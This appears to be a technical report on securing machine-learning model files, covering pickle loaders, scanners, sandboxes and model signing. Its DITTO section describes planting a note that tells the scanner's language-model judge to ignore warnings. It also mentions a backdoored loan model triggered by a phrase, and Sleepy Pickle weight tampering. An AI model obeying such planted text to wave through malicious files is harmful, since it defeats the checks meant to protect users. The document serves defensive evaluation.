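The analysis ends at the file name because it is ordinary text. The resulting policy lets a file create a `Model` and call one function. It does not permit a pickle to use `os.system`, which is on neither the list of allowed classes nor the list of allowed functions.

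At load time, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces both lists. For an unlisted import, it puts an inert placeholder where the object should be and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Kellas and colleagues chose this design because Python lets programs attach new data to an object at any time, so the source code can't show everything a benign file may contain. Many models contain records left over from training that aren't used to make predictions. Twelve flair models contained unexpected items of this kind and still worked.

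Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 models labelled malicious. They counted a benign model as a success only if it gave the same output as it did with an ordinary loader. The results varied a great deal by library:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (objects in images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
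| YOLOv5 (objects in images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

Weights-only mode loaded every model from twelve libraries and none from the other four. Most of PickleBall's failures came from the two YOLO libraries, many of them because the files used inconsistent names for the same class and PickleBall's policy contained only one of those names. Without YOLO, PickleBall would have loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%, against 83% for weights-only mode. A company can therefore learn more from its own list of libraries than from the overall rate of 79.8%.

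PickleBall blocked all 84 models thought to be malicious. Qin and colleagues later examined one of them, a tweet sentiment classifier, ran it in a sandbox, and concluded it was benign. With that correction, PickleBall blocked all 83 malicious models and loaded 201 of 253 benign ones, or 79.4%.

The perfect score against malicious models came from a fairly easy test. Researchers had found 82 of the 84 models with scanners, so the set probably under-represents well-hidden attacks, and the payloads used functions such as `eval` and `system` that no sensible policy would allow. A harder test would use payloads built only from functions that the policy permits. PickleBall's policies let a file call between 61 and 64 functions, while the benign models in the test called between 2 and 11. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, though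 they know of no such attack on PickleBall or on weights-only mode.

PickleBall added 2.6% to loading time on average, with a median of 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds. Both loads in the comparison used the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the slowdown against an ordinary load could be larger. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library's code changes.

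The human work is a greater obstacle. Someone has to know which library and class a model belongs to. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, before they could analyze it. This is a modest amount of work for a company that runs many models from two or three libraries, but it would be hard to justify for a single model from an obscure library.

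### How scanners decide

A scanner checks a file for danger before an unmodified loader opens it. Most scanners judge a file by the names of the functions it imports. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a scanner based on machine learning, calls this approach shallow. ModelScan, made by the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist of names known to be dangerous. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of names known to be safe and flags everything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list.

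A denylist fails when an attacker finds a dangerous function that isn't on it, and Python has thousands of libraries to search. When Kellas and colleagues tried ModelScan on their 84 malicious models, it missed nine, five of them because they used functions that weren't on its list. Trail of Bits uploaded a pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face that would fetch a different model from the internet when loaded, and none of the scanners there flagged it.

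An allowlist doesn't have this weakness if its entries are chosen well. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) sets out the conditions that a safe import must meet. The import can't run code, directly or indirectly, and it can't read or change object attributes, obtain further functions, or start another round of deserialization.

These conditions rule out `getattr`, which YOLO models legitimately use, so a strict allowlist will always reject some harmless files. The list also needs constant maintenance. Promptfoo, which makes a competing scanner, notes in its announcement *open sourcing modelaudit* that new versions of Python and its libraries change the contents of a saved model. A list that suits files from Python 3.10 might flag clean models from 3.13.

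### Error rates in an independent comparison

In 2026 Qin and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of pickle scanners so far. They began with the 706 benign files they had inspected and nine malicious ones they had made to probe the scanners' weaknesses. PickleScan flagged 25.4% of the benign files it could read, and Fickling flagged 99.6%.

They then added the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, bringing the total to 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones. The last row of the table is DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built.

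| Scanner | Method | Files it could read, of 1,051 | False alarms | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Emulation and a language model | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

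The false alarms and misses are percentages of the files that each scanner could read, and this flatters ModelScan. Its published rates imply that it read 750 of the benign files and wrongly flagged 37 of them. It failed to read the other 209. A company that refuses any file its scanner can't read would therefore turn away 246 of the 959 benign files:

(37 + 209) ÷ 959 = 25.7%

On that basis, ModelScan blocks about as many harmless files as PickleScan, and it also misses seven malicious ones. If the company instead treats unreadable files as clean, it lets in every malicious file that the scanner couldn't open.

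Some files are unreadable to a scanner because it parses them differently from the framework. Frameworks accept pickles inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, and each scanner has its own code for finding them. If that code doesn't match the framework's, the scanner may miss a pickle that the framework later loads. Qin and colleagues included seven such malicious files, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to read any of them. PickleScan's 0% rate of missed files excludes these seven.

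Trail of Bits' own figures for Fickling are the opposite of those in the comparison, with 100% of malicious files caught and 99% of safe files passed. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two tests used different allowlists. Trail of Bits tested one made for machine learning, which its staff compiled by examining the imports in 3,000 pickle files from top Hugging Face repositories. Users switch it on with a separate command. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few basic Python names, such as `set` and `bool`. Almost every real model imports something from PyTorch or NumPy, so a scanner with that list will flag almost all of them.

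The choice of test files probably helped Fickling too. Trail of Bits took its safe files from public Hugging Face repositories, the same source it used to compile the list, and made its malicious files by inserting payloads into the safe ones. Fickling automatically flags any payload that imports an unlisted function. The 99% figure is a fair estimate for popular models of the same period, but a company with its own unusual models should expect more false alarms.

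### Emulation and a language model

DITTO tries to assess what a file does with a function rather than the function's name. It passes the file to the framework's own loader, such as PyTorch's, which finds and unpacks the pickle exactly as it would in production. DITTO then intercepts the pickle before Python can execute it. This is why it could read all 1,051 files, including the seven that the other scanners failed on.

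DITTO then emulates the pickle machine. It executes harmless opcodes as usual, but when it reaches an import, a call or a change to an object that isn't on PyTorch's approved list, it records what would have happened and puts a symbol on the stack in place of the result. Later steps that use the symbol refer back to it, so the record links each suspicious import to everything the file does with that import.

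A full record averages 2,995 steps. DITTO keeps only the steps connected to something suspicious, about 404 on average, and sends them to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt includes the rule that a benign file should only load a model's structure and weights, and the language model must judge whether this file does anything else. In the record for a YOLO file, `getattr` fetches the method that runs the detection head, a normal part of rebuilding the model, while in the record for one malicious file, `eval` runs a string of code. The other three scanners flag both files.

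Over three runs, DITTO produced 20 false alarms, about seven per run. In seven of the 20 cases, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but labelled the file malicious. In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to tell whether the file was malicious. When Qin and colleagues skipped the trimming step and sent the full record, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

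The choice of language model matters at least as much. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified all 1,051 files correctly. The 24 were mostly demonstrations that do something harmless, such as printing a message, so a lenient judge might reasonably pass them. Still, a company can't assume that DITTO's published error rates will hold with a different model.

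Language models also give attackers a new target, because a file can contain text addressed to the model. Qin and colleagues hid an attack in a long, otherwise benign record, with a note telling the model to ignore warnings. DITTO detected the attack, but a single preliminary test is weak evidence that it would withstand a persistent attacker. DITTO's default setup also sends part of each file's record to an outside service, which could rule out that setup for confidential models.

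### What the error rates mean for 10,000 files

False-alarm rates matter so much because malicious files are rare. Suppose a company screens 10,000 benign pickles and five malicious ones, and that the scanner catches all five. With PickleScan's 25.4% rate:

10,000 × 0.254 = 2,540 false alarms

5 ÷ (2,540 + 5) = 0.2% of alarms are real

With DITTO's 0.7% rate:

10,000 × 0.007 = 70 false alarms

5 ÷ (70 + 5) = 6.7% of alarms are real

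At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 424 hours to check PickleScan's alarms and 12.5 hours to check DITTO's. Only one in 509 of PickleScan's alarms would be real, and people who see hundreds of false alarms in a row are likely to start approving files without looking. DITTO takes nearly 12 hours to run on the whole collection, compared with 34 minutes for PickleScan, but computer time is much cheaper than a reviewer's time.

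The 25.4% rate may be slightly too high for an ordinary collection, because Qin and colleagues' sample included the 21 files that Hugging Face had already rated "unsafe", and PickleScan flagged all of them. Without those files, its rate was 22.8%, which would still mean 2,280 false alarms.

### A test for using a scan as a gate

If a clean scan is enough to let a file into an unrestricted loader, the malicious files a scanner misses matter more than its false alarms. DITTO missed none of 92 malicious files, but a scanner with a 1% miss rate would still have about a 40% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan about 300 malicious files without a miss.

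Even that would measure performance only against known attacks. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are freely available, so an attacker can run them privately and keep changing a file until it passes. A convincing test would give skilled outsiders the company's exact scanner and framework versions, and several weeks to get a harmless payload past both. If they succeed even once, the scan can't be the only barrier, because a real attacker could use the same file against every company with the same setup.

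The test should also include damaged and malformed files. Cisco generated malformed pickles to test its own scanner, found that some crashed it, and had to add checks to keep it running. A gate has to refuse a file when the scanner crashes or can't read it, and the company should count those refusals as false alarms if the file was benign. It should also measure false alarms on its own models, since rates from Hugging Face depend heavily on how many YOLO files are in the sample. It would need to rerun the test after each update to the scanner, the framework or the language model behind the scanner.

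None of the published evaluations comes close to this standard. Trail of Bits, which sells no alternative format, still advises readers of its Fickling announcement to avoid pickle if they can. Scans remain useful for finding careless attacks and for choosing which files a person should examine. McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends scanning models before first loading them, after training, and before deployment, in case someone has tampered with a file in storage.

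A company that wants to admit pickles now has better grounds for relying on weights-only mode in a fully patched PyTorch. The loader checks the same instructions it is about to execute, so there is no separate scanner that might read the file differently. Pickles that load this way contain little more than tensors and simple containers, so they are also the easiest to convert to safetensors. For the YOLO, flair and PyAnnote models that weights-only mode rejects, the company would have to generate and maintain a PickleBall policy, have someone review each additional function, or load the model where malicious code could do little damage.

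## The view that every model is an untrusted program and belongs in a sandbox

A company bans formats or scans files to keep malicious files out of production. It uses a sandbox because it assumes one will get in anyway. Code hidden in the file can't steal customer data or passwords if the sandbox contains none, and it can't send anything out without a network connection.

### What the developers of the loaders advise

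The developers of three widely used programs for running models recommend sandboxes. According to TensorFlow's security policy, "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 has almost the same sentence and asks users to "prefer" a sandbox. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* has the firmest wording: "Always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment such as a sandbox".

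The llama.cpp advice is notable because the program runs GGUF files, which have no instruction for calling a function. But llama.cpp manages memory by hand, so a false number in a file can make it write outside the memory it has reserved. Debian's *CVE-2026-27940* describes such a flaw, which got past an earlier fix to the same code. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, five of which were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. Attackers could reach some of these through a model file and others only through the server or an Android app.

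Even a file of plain values can be dangerous if a program uses them without checking them. TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a string stored in a checkpoint. Whoever wrote the checkpoint then chooses which file the program reads or overwrites.

TensorFlow's developers say there are "no good ways" to detect malicious models, and llama.cpp's developers say there are no reliable ways. DITTO's low error rates partly rebut these claims for pickle files, but not for TensorFlow graphs or GGUF files.

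The policies also affect which bugs get fixed. TensorFlow's developers treat memory corruption as a security issue only if a benign production model can trigger it. A bug that only a malicious model can trigger may therefore get no security advisory or urgent patch. A company that loads strangers' SavedModel files can't rely on updates to protect it, because TensorFlow's developers expect it to run them in a sandbox.

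All three policies apply to untrusted models, which PyTorch and llama.cpp define as models from unknown developers or built with data from unknown sources. Both add that trust "is not binary". The strict view is that all models should be loaded in isolation, even those from trusted sources, because an attacker can steal a trusted author's account and a well-meaning author can pass on someone else's file.

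### Five ways to isolate a load

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind one of them can let a program take over the whole machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the code inside can reach. The start-up times below come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a comparison by Edera, which sells a competing sandbox.

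The lightest option is an ordinary process that has no special rights and may make only certain system calls. An older TensorFlow policy recommended nsjail, a tool that sets this up. If the system-call filter forbids starting other programs, the 35-byte pickle from Python's documentation fails when it tries to open a shell. The process still uses the host's kernel, so a malicious model could exploit a kernel flaw through any permitted call. Edera did not time this option, but the filter adds only a short check to each call. The larger burden is working out which calls a loader needs, and doing so again when its libraries change.

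A container gives a process its own view of files, other processes and the network. Code inside can't see the host's files unless someone shares them. However, every container on a machine uses the host's kernel. Docker, the best-known container tool, blocks only about 44 system calls by default. A Docker container started in 0.57 seconds.

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes gVisor's two parts, the Sentry, which answers system calls, and the Gofer, which handles files. The Sentry has its own versions of system calls, so a sandboxed program usually can't reach flaws in the host's versions. But two sandboxes that open the same model file may read one shared copy in the host's memory, and timing differences can then leak information between them. Giving each sandbox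 its own copy avoids this. gVisor started in 0.68 seconds, about a tenth of a second more than Docker.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel still needs a second flaw to escape the virtual machine, either in the small program that runs the machine or in the host's virtualisation code. Firecracker, a widely used microVM, took 2.4 seconds to start, and Kata Containers, which puts a container inside a light virtual machine, took 1.9 seconds.

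A separate physical machine shares no kernel, memory or processor with production. The two are still connected through the network, any common storage, and the tools administrators use to control both. This option means paying for a whole machine, and it takes longer to prepare than any of the other sandboxing options.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products at their default settings on one server. They counted the different system calls that reached the host while a Python program loaded two data-analysis libraries. They also tried 14 system features that past attacks had used, and ran 28 checks for details of the host that should have been hidden.

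| Product | Type | Different system calls to the host | Features within reach, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Even the microVMs that look no safer than a container in the fourth column are safer, because most of the features in that column belong to the guest's own kernel. An attacker who exploits one still has to break out of the virtual machine. In a container, those features belong to the host. Daytona's figures also make containers look worse than they need to be, because Daytona runs them in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter.

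A sandbox's defaults and updates matter as much as its type. Arrakis lets ordinary programs inside the sandbox use the processor's virtualisation features, which gives an attacker more code to probe. The version of Firecracker that E2B installs by default on customers' own servers had not changed for 399 days. microsandbox's engine has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count that in its favour because they found no academic study of the engine and no automated testing for them.

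Once a sandbox is running, the slowdown depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation, but some for system calls, file operations and network traffic. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) explains that allocating memory is also slower because gVisor has to map each block twice. In the same paper's experiments, containers and gVisor slowed down as other busy workloads competed for the host's memory, while Firecracker did not, because it had reserved its memory at the start.

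MicroVMs can be harder to host than gVisor. gVisor's developers argue that microVMs need physical servers, while gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. These developers have a competing product, and some cloud providers do allow one virtual machine inside another, but a company should check whether its provider does before it commits to Firecracker.

### Settings that matter at every level

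Researchers have repeatedly found ways to escape containers and virtual machines, so a company should design its sandbox assuming the isolation might fail. Keeping production passwords and anything else worth stealing out of the sandbox matters more than choosing a microVM over a container.

The sandbox should have no outbound network access, so that hostile code can't fetch further instructions, send data out or attack other machines. The company therefore has to download the model and any libraries beforehand, which also fixes the exact versions it tests.

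The sandbox should contain no credentials. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TCHST 301*, an attacker with a data scientist's credentials can steal or overwrite other models, or take over the company's cloud account. Passwords are often stored in environment variables, the settings that a program inherits when it starts. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* describes a 2026 flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models, that could leak those variables along with other users' prompts. Cloud machines can also obtain credentials from a local network address, so the administrator must block that address.

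The model file and the libraries should be read-only, because hostile code could otherwise alter the loader for the next user. The only writable location should be an empty output folder. Limits on memory, processor time, disk space and the number of processes stop a file from using up the host's resources.

The company should destroy the sandbox after each job. PyTorch's developers build their releases on machines that they discard after one use, because an attacker with access to a long-lived machine could wait there for a later build. The Hacker News reported in 2024 that the security firm HiddenLayer had found a way to hijack Hugging Face's online converter with a malicious model. An attacker could then tamper with models that other people submitted and use the converter's name to propose changes to any repository. If the converter had held no shared credentials and been destroyed after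 every file, the attack would not have exposed anyone else.

### Opening a file once: a 14 GB example

The most economical use of a sandbox is to open the file once, write its tensors to a weights-only file, and destroy everything else. Suppose a company wants a language model with 7 billion weights that exists only as a pickle, and PyTorch's weights-only mode refuses to load it. Each weight takes 2 bytes:

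7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes = 14 GB

The conversion could go as follows:

1. A download server fetches the file, records its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and puts it on a read-only disk.
2. An administrator's script starts a microVM with no network, credentials or GPU. It has 32 GB of memory, enough for two copies of the weights, and an empty 15 GB disk.
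3. A program inside loads the pickle without restrictions, takes the table of tensors and writes a safetensors file to the empty disk.
4. The host copies that file out as a plain stream of bytes and destroys the microVM. It doesn't mount the disk as a file system, because hostile code could have corrupted the disk to attack the host.
5. A separate program checks the new file before anyone loads it.

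Reading and writing take 28 seconds on a disk that moves 1 GB per second. By Edera's figures, a Firecracker microVM takes 1.8 seconds longer to start than a Docker container, which adds about 6% to that time. The job runs only once per model, so saving those two seconds is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation.

The new file deserves no more trust than the old one, since hostile code may have written it. The first check is its size. If the header takes up 40,000 bytes, the file must be:

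8 + 40,000 + 14,000,000,000 = 14,000,040,008 bytes

The official safetensors reader rejects any other length. The checking program should then compare the tensors' names and shapes with those that the library's code expects for this design, and reject the file if any are missing or extra. It should also look for infinite or undefined values, which the safetensors reader does not check for.

A file can pass all of these checks, with the correct names, shapes and sizes, and still contain altered weights. Code hidden in the pickle runs in the same process as the conversion program, so it can change the weights in memory before they are written to the new file, or replace the function that writes them. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites Sleepy Pickle, a published attack that uses a pickle to modify a model's weights.

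The company can catch this kind of change by comparing the new weights with the originals, without running the pickle. A program outside the microVM can read the raw numbers in the checkpoint's `data/` folder and check that each tensor in the safetensors file has an exact match there. Tensors that the checkpoint stores in a different order, or as part of a larger block, need extra handling.

An exact match shows that loading did not change the weights, but it can't reveal that the author trained the model to misbehave.

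### Serving a model from inside the sandbox

Some models can't leave the sandbox because converting them to a weights-only file would lose too much of the model. The company can keep such a model in isolation permanently and send requests to it, but this protects the company much less than a one-time conversion would.

A sandbox may not protect customers' data, because the data has to go into the sandbox with the model. gVisor's developers note that a sandbox may add little for a database, since the data an attacker wants is already inside. The same is true of a model that reads medical records or private photographs. PyTorch's policy tells users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model at all, "even if runs in a sandboxed environment".

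Blocking outbound network access doesn't fully prevent a model from leaking data, because the model still has to return answers. For example, hostile code in an image classifier could store the photographs it receives. If the attacker is also a customer, the code could recognise their request and hide part of someone else's photograph in the reply.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require Chrome's developers to treat the output of any model that handles untrusted input as untrusted too. The developers either process that output in another sandbox or limit it to a simple type, such as a list of numbers. For the image classifier, the company could accept only one label from a fixed list and a score rounded to two decimal places, which leaves little room to hide data from a stolen photograph. It couldn't restrict the output of a model that writes free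 text this tightly. Running a separate copy for each customer, as llama.cpp's advice on keeping tenants apart implies, would at least stop one customer's data from reaching another.

Hostile code also has more time to act when a model is served permanently. *My model is malware to you* (2025) shows that attackers can build a TensorFlow model that loads normally and then performs harmful actions when it runs. Converting a pickle to safetensors removes the file's instructions, but a TensorFlow graph that stays in service keeps all of its operations.

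### Why GPUs weaken the sandbox

Serving a large model usually requires a GPU, but converting a file doesn't. The GPU's driver runs inside the host's kernel with full privileges, and sandboxed code has to constantly send it complicated requests. The toolkits that connect containers to GPUs add more privileged software on the host.

gVisor loses much of its advantage here. For ordinary system calls, the Sentry does the work itself. For GPU requests, as gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, it copies the request and passes it to NVIDIA's driver on the host. A filter allows only the types of request on gVisor's list, so a flaw in an unlisted driver feature stays out of reach, while a flaw in a listed one is as exposed as it would be without gVisor. gVisor also adds no isolation within the GPU hardware and doesn't check the memory transfers. In return, programs that spend most of their time on the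 GPU run at nearly full speed.

Installing driver updates promptly is therefore essential, but gVisor can make this harder. It works only with specific driver versions, because NVIDIA may change the layout of requests between releases. If NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in a version that gVisor doesn't yet support, a company using gVisor must either wait for support or run an unsupported combination.

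The GPU can also carry data or code from one job to another. TensorFlow's policy warns that one program may be able to infer another's data from the way the other uses a shared GPU, and that hardware flaws might let an attacker leave code running on it. Destroying a container doesn't clear the GPU. An untrusted model that needs a GPU is best run on a machine whose GPU no other job uses. This is expensive, which is another reason to convert the model and retire the original file if possible.

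### Watching a file load

A sandbox can also record what a file does. Dreadnode's *Dyana* is a free tool that loads a model in a Docker container with no network, no special privileges, and limits on memory and processes, while a second program monitors it from outside. Dyana reports GPU memory use, files opened, attempts to use the network, and more than 40 kinds of suspicious event, such as one program injecting code into another.

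Loading weights should only involve reading files and filling memory, so engineers should reject a checkpoint if the sandbox reports that it tried to contact an unknown server or open a folder of passwords. A benign model could also do some of these things, for example by trying to download a missing vocabulary file, but an engineer can usually tell the difference.

A quiet report proves much less. By default, Dreadnode's tool stops after 60 seconds and gives the model a single input, "This is an example sentence." Large models often need a longer limit just to finish loading. Hostile code could wait an hour, or act only on a certain date, in a certain company's network, or after a certain phrase. Even code that acts at random is hard to catch. If it runs in one load out of every thousand, ten test loads have about a 1% chance of revealing it:

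1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The code can also check whether it is being observed. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, gVisor reported its kernel version as "4.19.0-gvisor", which reveals the sandbox to any program that checks. A missing network is another clue. An observer could disguise some of these signs, but an attacker can test code against Dyana, which is freely available, like the scanners. Observation is therefore best used to reject files, not to justify moving them out of the sandbox.

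### Disarming a file by rebuilding it

Email security products often take apart every attachment and build a clean copy without first deciding whether the original is malicious. Gilkarov and Dubin applied this method, called content disarm and reconstruction, to pickle files.

Before a pickle can call a function, their loader checks the function and its arguments against a set of rules. If the rules forbid the call, the loader skips it and tries to load the rest of the file, whereas most restricted loaders stop at the first forbidden import. It then writes whatever it has recovered to a new pickle or safetensors file.

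Gilkarov and Dubin tested the loader on 129 benign PyTorch models and 61 malicious files from Hugging Face. They compared it with two existing restricted loaders.

| | New loader | Two existing loaders |
|---|---|---|
| Benign models loaded | 129 of 129 | 129 of 129 |
| Attacks blocked | 61 of 61 | 61 of 61 |
| Malicious plain pickles recovered | 9 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Malicious PyTorch files recovered | 10 of 35 | 0 of 35 |

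The results differ only in the last two rows, where the new loader recovered 19 of 61 files (31%). Many of the other files probably had little to recover, because an attacker who replaces the instructions for rebuilding an object with a command destroys the object. The researchers counted a file as recovered if it loaded, which doesn't show that the model inside still works.

The perfect scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The benign models were mostly standard designs that all three loaders could handle, without the difficulties that YOLO models cause. Blocking depends entirely on the rules, which need the same upkeep as a scanner's lists.

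The 19 recovered models are also of doubtful value to a company, because whoever added the attack could have altered the weights too, and Gilkarov and Dubin did not test the step meant to clean those. For a popular model, downloading a clean copy from the original author is simpler and safer. Rebuilding is more useful as a routine step for files that nobody suspects, since it produces a clean safetensors file without anyone having to judge whether the original is safe. Used this way, it is a conversion with a restricted loader, and it should run in a sandbox in case the rules have a gap.

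### Whether sandboxes excuse bad formats

If engineers can always put a pickle in a sandbox, they have little reason to replace it, and model authors have little reason to publish in a safer format. The company then pays for isolation indefinitely, and one wrong sandbox setting exposes it to every old pickle file at once.

Current industry practice on isolation provides some evidence for this worry. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs address the danger only partially, often by leaving it to the user. They also report that Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, relies mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks and does not publicly document any scanning of uploaded models for malware. That isolation protects Kaggle's own machines, but not a user who downloads a model to a laptop.

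The objection is much stronger against permanent serving than against conversion. A converted model leaves the sandbox as a safetensors file and the company can delete the pickle, so each conversion reduces the number of pickles in use. A model served permanently from the sandbox can keep its old format indefinitely. To limit this, the company could give each one an expiry date and charge the cost of isolation to the team that wants it.

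A company can easily measure whether this works by counting the pickles that stay in the sandbox. Suppose 40 enter in a year, and engineers convert 34 of them within a month. Someone can then review each of the remaining six as an exception. If 30 are still there a year later and the number is growing, the sandbox has become the excuse that critics predicted, and the company would do better to stop admitting new pickles until the backlog is gone.

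## The view that the origin of a model matters more than its format

Suppose a bank has a pickle model that its own staff trained and saved, and a safetensors model from an account unknown to the bank. A strict format rule prohibits the pickle and allows the safetensors model. But the account's owner may have trained that model to approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase. The safetensors reader's checks would not catch this, so the bank may reasonably trust its own pickle more.

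People who would judge models by origin want to know who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out this approach. Model producers make signed claims about their models, and each user decides whose claims to believe. A producer might claim that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process and inputs, or reached a certain test score. If a claim turns out to be false, users know which producer to stop trusting.

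CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle as one format rule that a company might apply alongside its signature checks, and it does not propose giving up such rules.

### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that works with any model format. Signing and checking a model takes six steps:

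1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the signer is one the company accepts.
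5. It hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.
6. It loads the model only if everything matches.

Signing one manifest for the whole model is safer than signing each file, because an attacker could combine separately signed files from old and new versions. If the manifest lists a hash for each file, users can check only the files they need, such as the safetensors weights in a repository that also offers a pickle.

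Publishers can sign their files with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore, a signing framework that issues short-lived certificates. A thief can use a stolen long-lived key for years, whereas a short-lived certificate soon expires. Sigstore also keeps a public log, and *Sentry* (2025) explains that this log helps users verify the signed files.

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Users should verify the model after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it, in case someone has changed the stored copy.

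### What happens when one byte changes

Consider a toy model with two files. `weights.txt` contains the single character `1`, and `config.json` contains `{}`. After the publisher signs the model, an attacker changes the `1` to a `2` on the download server. The table shows the first eight characters of each SHA-256 hash:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
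|---|---|---|---|
| `weights.txt` | `6b86b273` | `d4735e3a` | Mismatch |
| `config.json` | `44136fa3` | `44136fa3` | Match |

The two versions of `weights.txt` differ by one byte, but their hashes look unrelated. The user's program finds the mismatch and rejects the whole model, as it would if one byte were altered in a 14 GB pickle or safetensors file.

The attacker could write the altered model's hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match it. They could sign the new manifest with their own key, which would produce a valid signature from the wrong signer. A program that accepts any valid signature would load the altered model, so the company needs a list of signers it trusts.

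An attacker could also leave both files unchanged and add a third. The company should reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since another program might load it. The attacker could also supply an older release that the publisher signed but has since withdrawn. Its signature and hashes would be correct, so the company also has to specify which release it wants.

### What a signature can't prove

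A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. It doesn't prove that the key's owner still controlled it, or that the signer was honest, since someone who builds a malicious model can sign it too.

The signer may also have been careless. If a researcher at the bank downloads a pickle, trains it further and signs the result, any malicious code in the download will have run on her machine and could have altered the new model before she signed it. The bank would then have a valid in-house signature on a compromised model. To prevent this, it could keep the signing key in a controlled build system that never loads pickles from outside.

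Another problem is that many people run quantized versions of a model, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, rather than the files the original author released. Third parties often make these versions. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who repackage models now influence much of what typical users can run. The original author's signature doesn't cover the quantized files. A repackager can sign them, but a dishonest one could sign a tampered version just as easily.

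In principle, a user could repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to do this. Nineteen named the release of llama.cpp that made the file, but none fully described how it had been compiled, which can change the weights.

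After supplying two settings missing from the published descriptions of four repositories, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files with exactly matching tensors on a standard x86 processor. An exact match matters because an attacker can hide tampering among small differences that a user tolerates. In their tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or roughly three million, could pass for harmless variation between builds.

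A company can avoid most of this work by downloading the signed original and quantizing it in-house. However, if the original weights are malicious, the quantized weights will be too.

### Impersonation

Few engineers check signatures. Many decide whether to trust a model based on its publisher's name and download count, and attackers can exploit both.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a campaign that began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, spread across seven Hugging Face accounts, that posed as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained only a script, not a model, and the script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the machines of users who allowed the repository's code to run.

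Hugging Face's automated scans did not detect the threat. The company removed the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The number of infected machines is unknown, and Pluto Security warned that it could differ greatly from the number of downloads.

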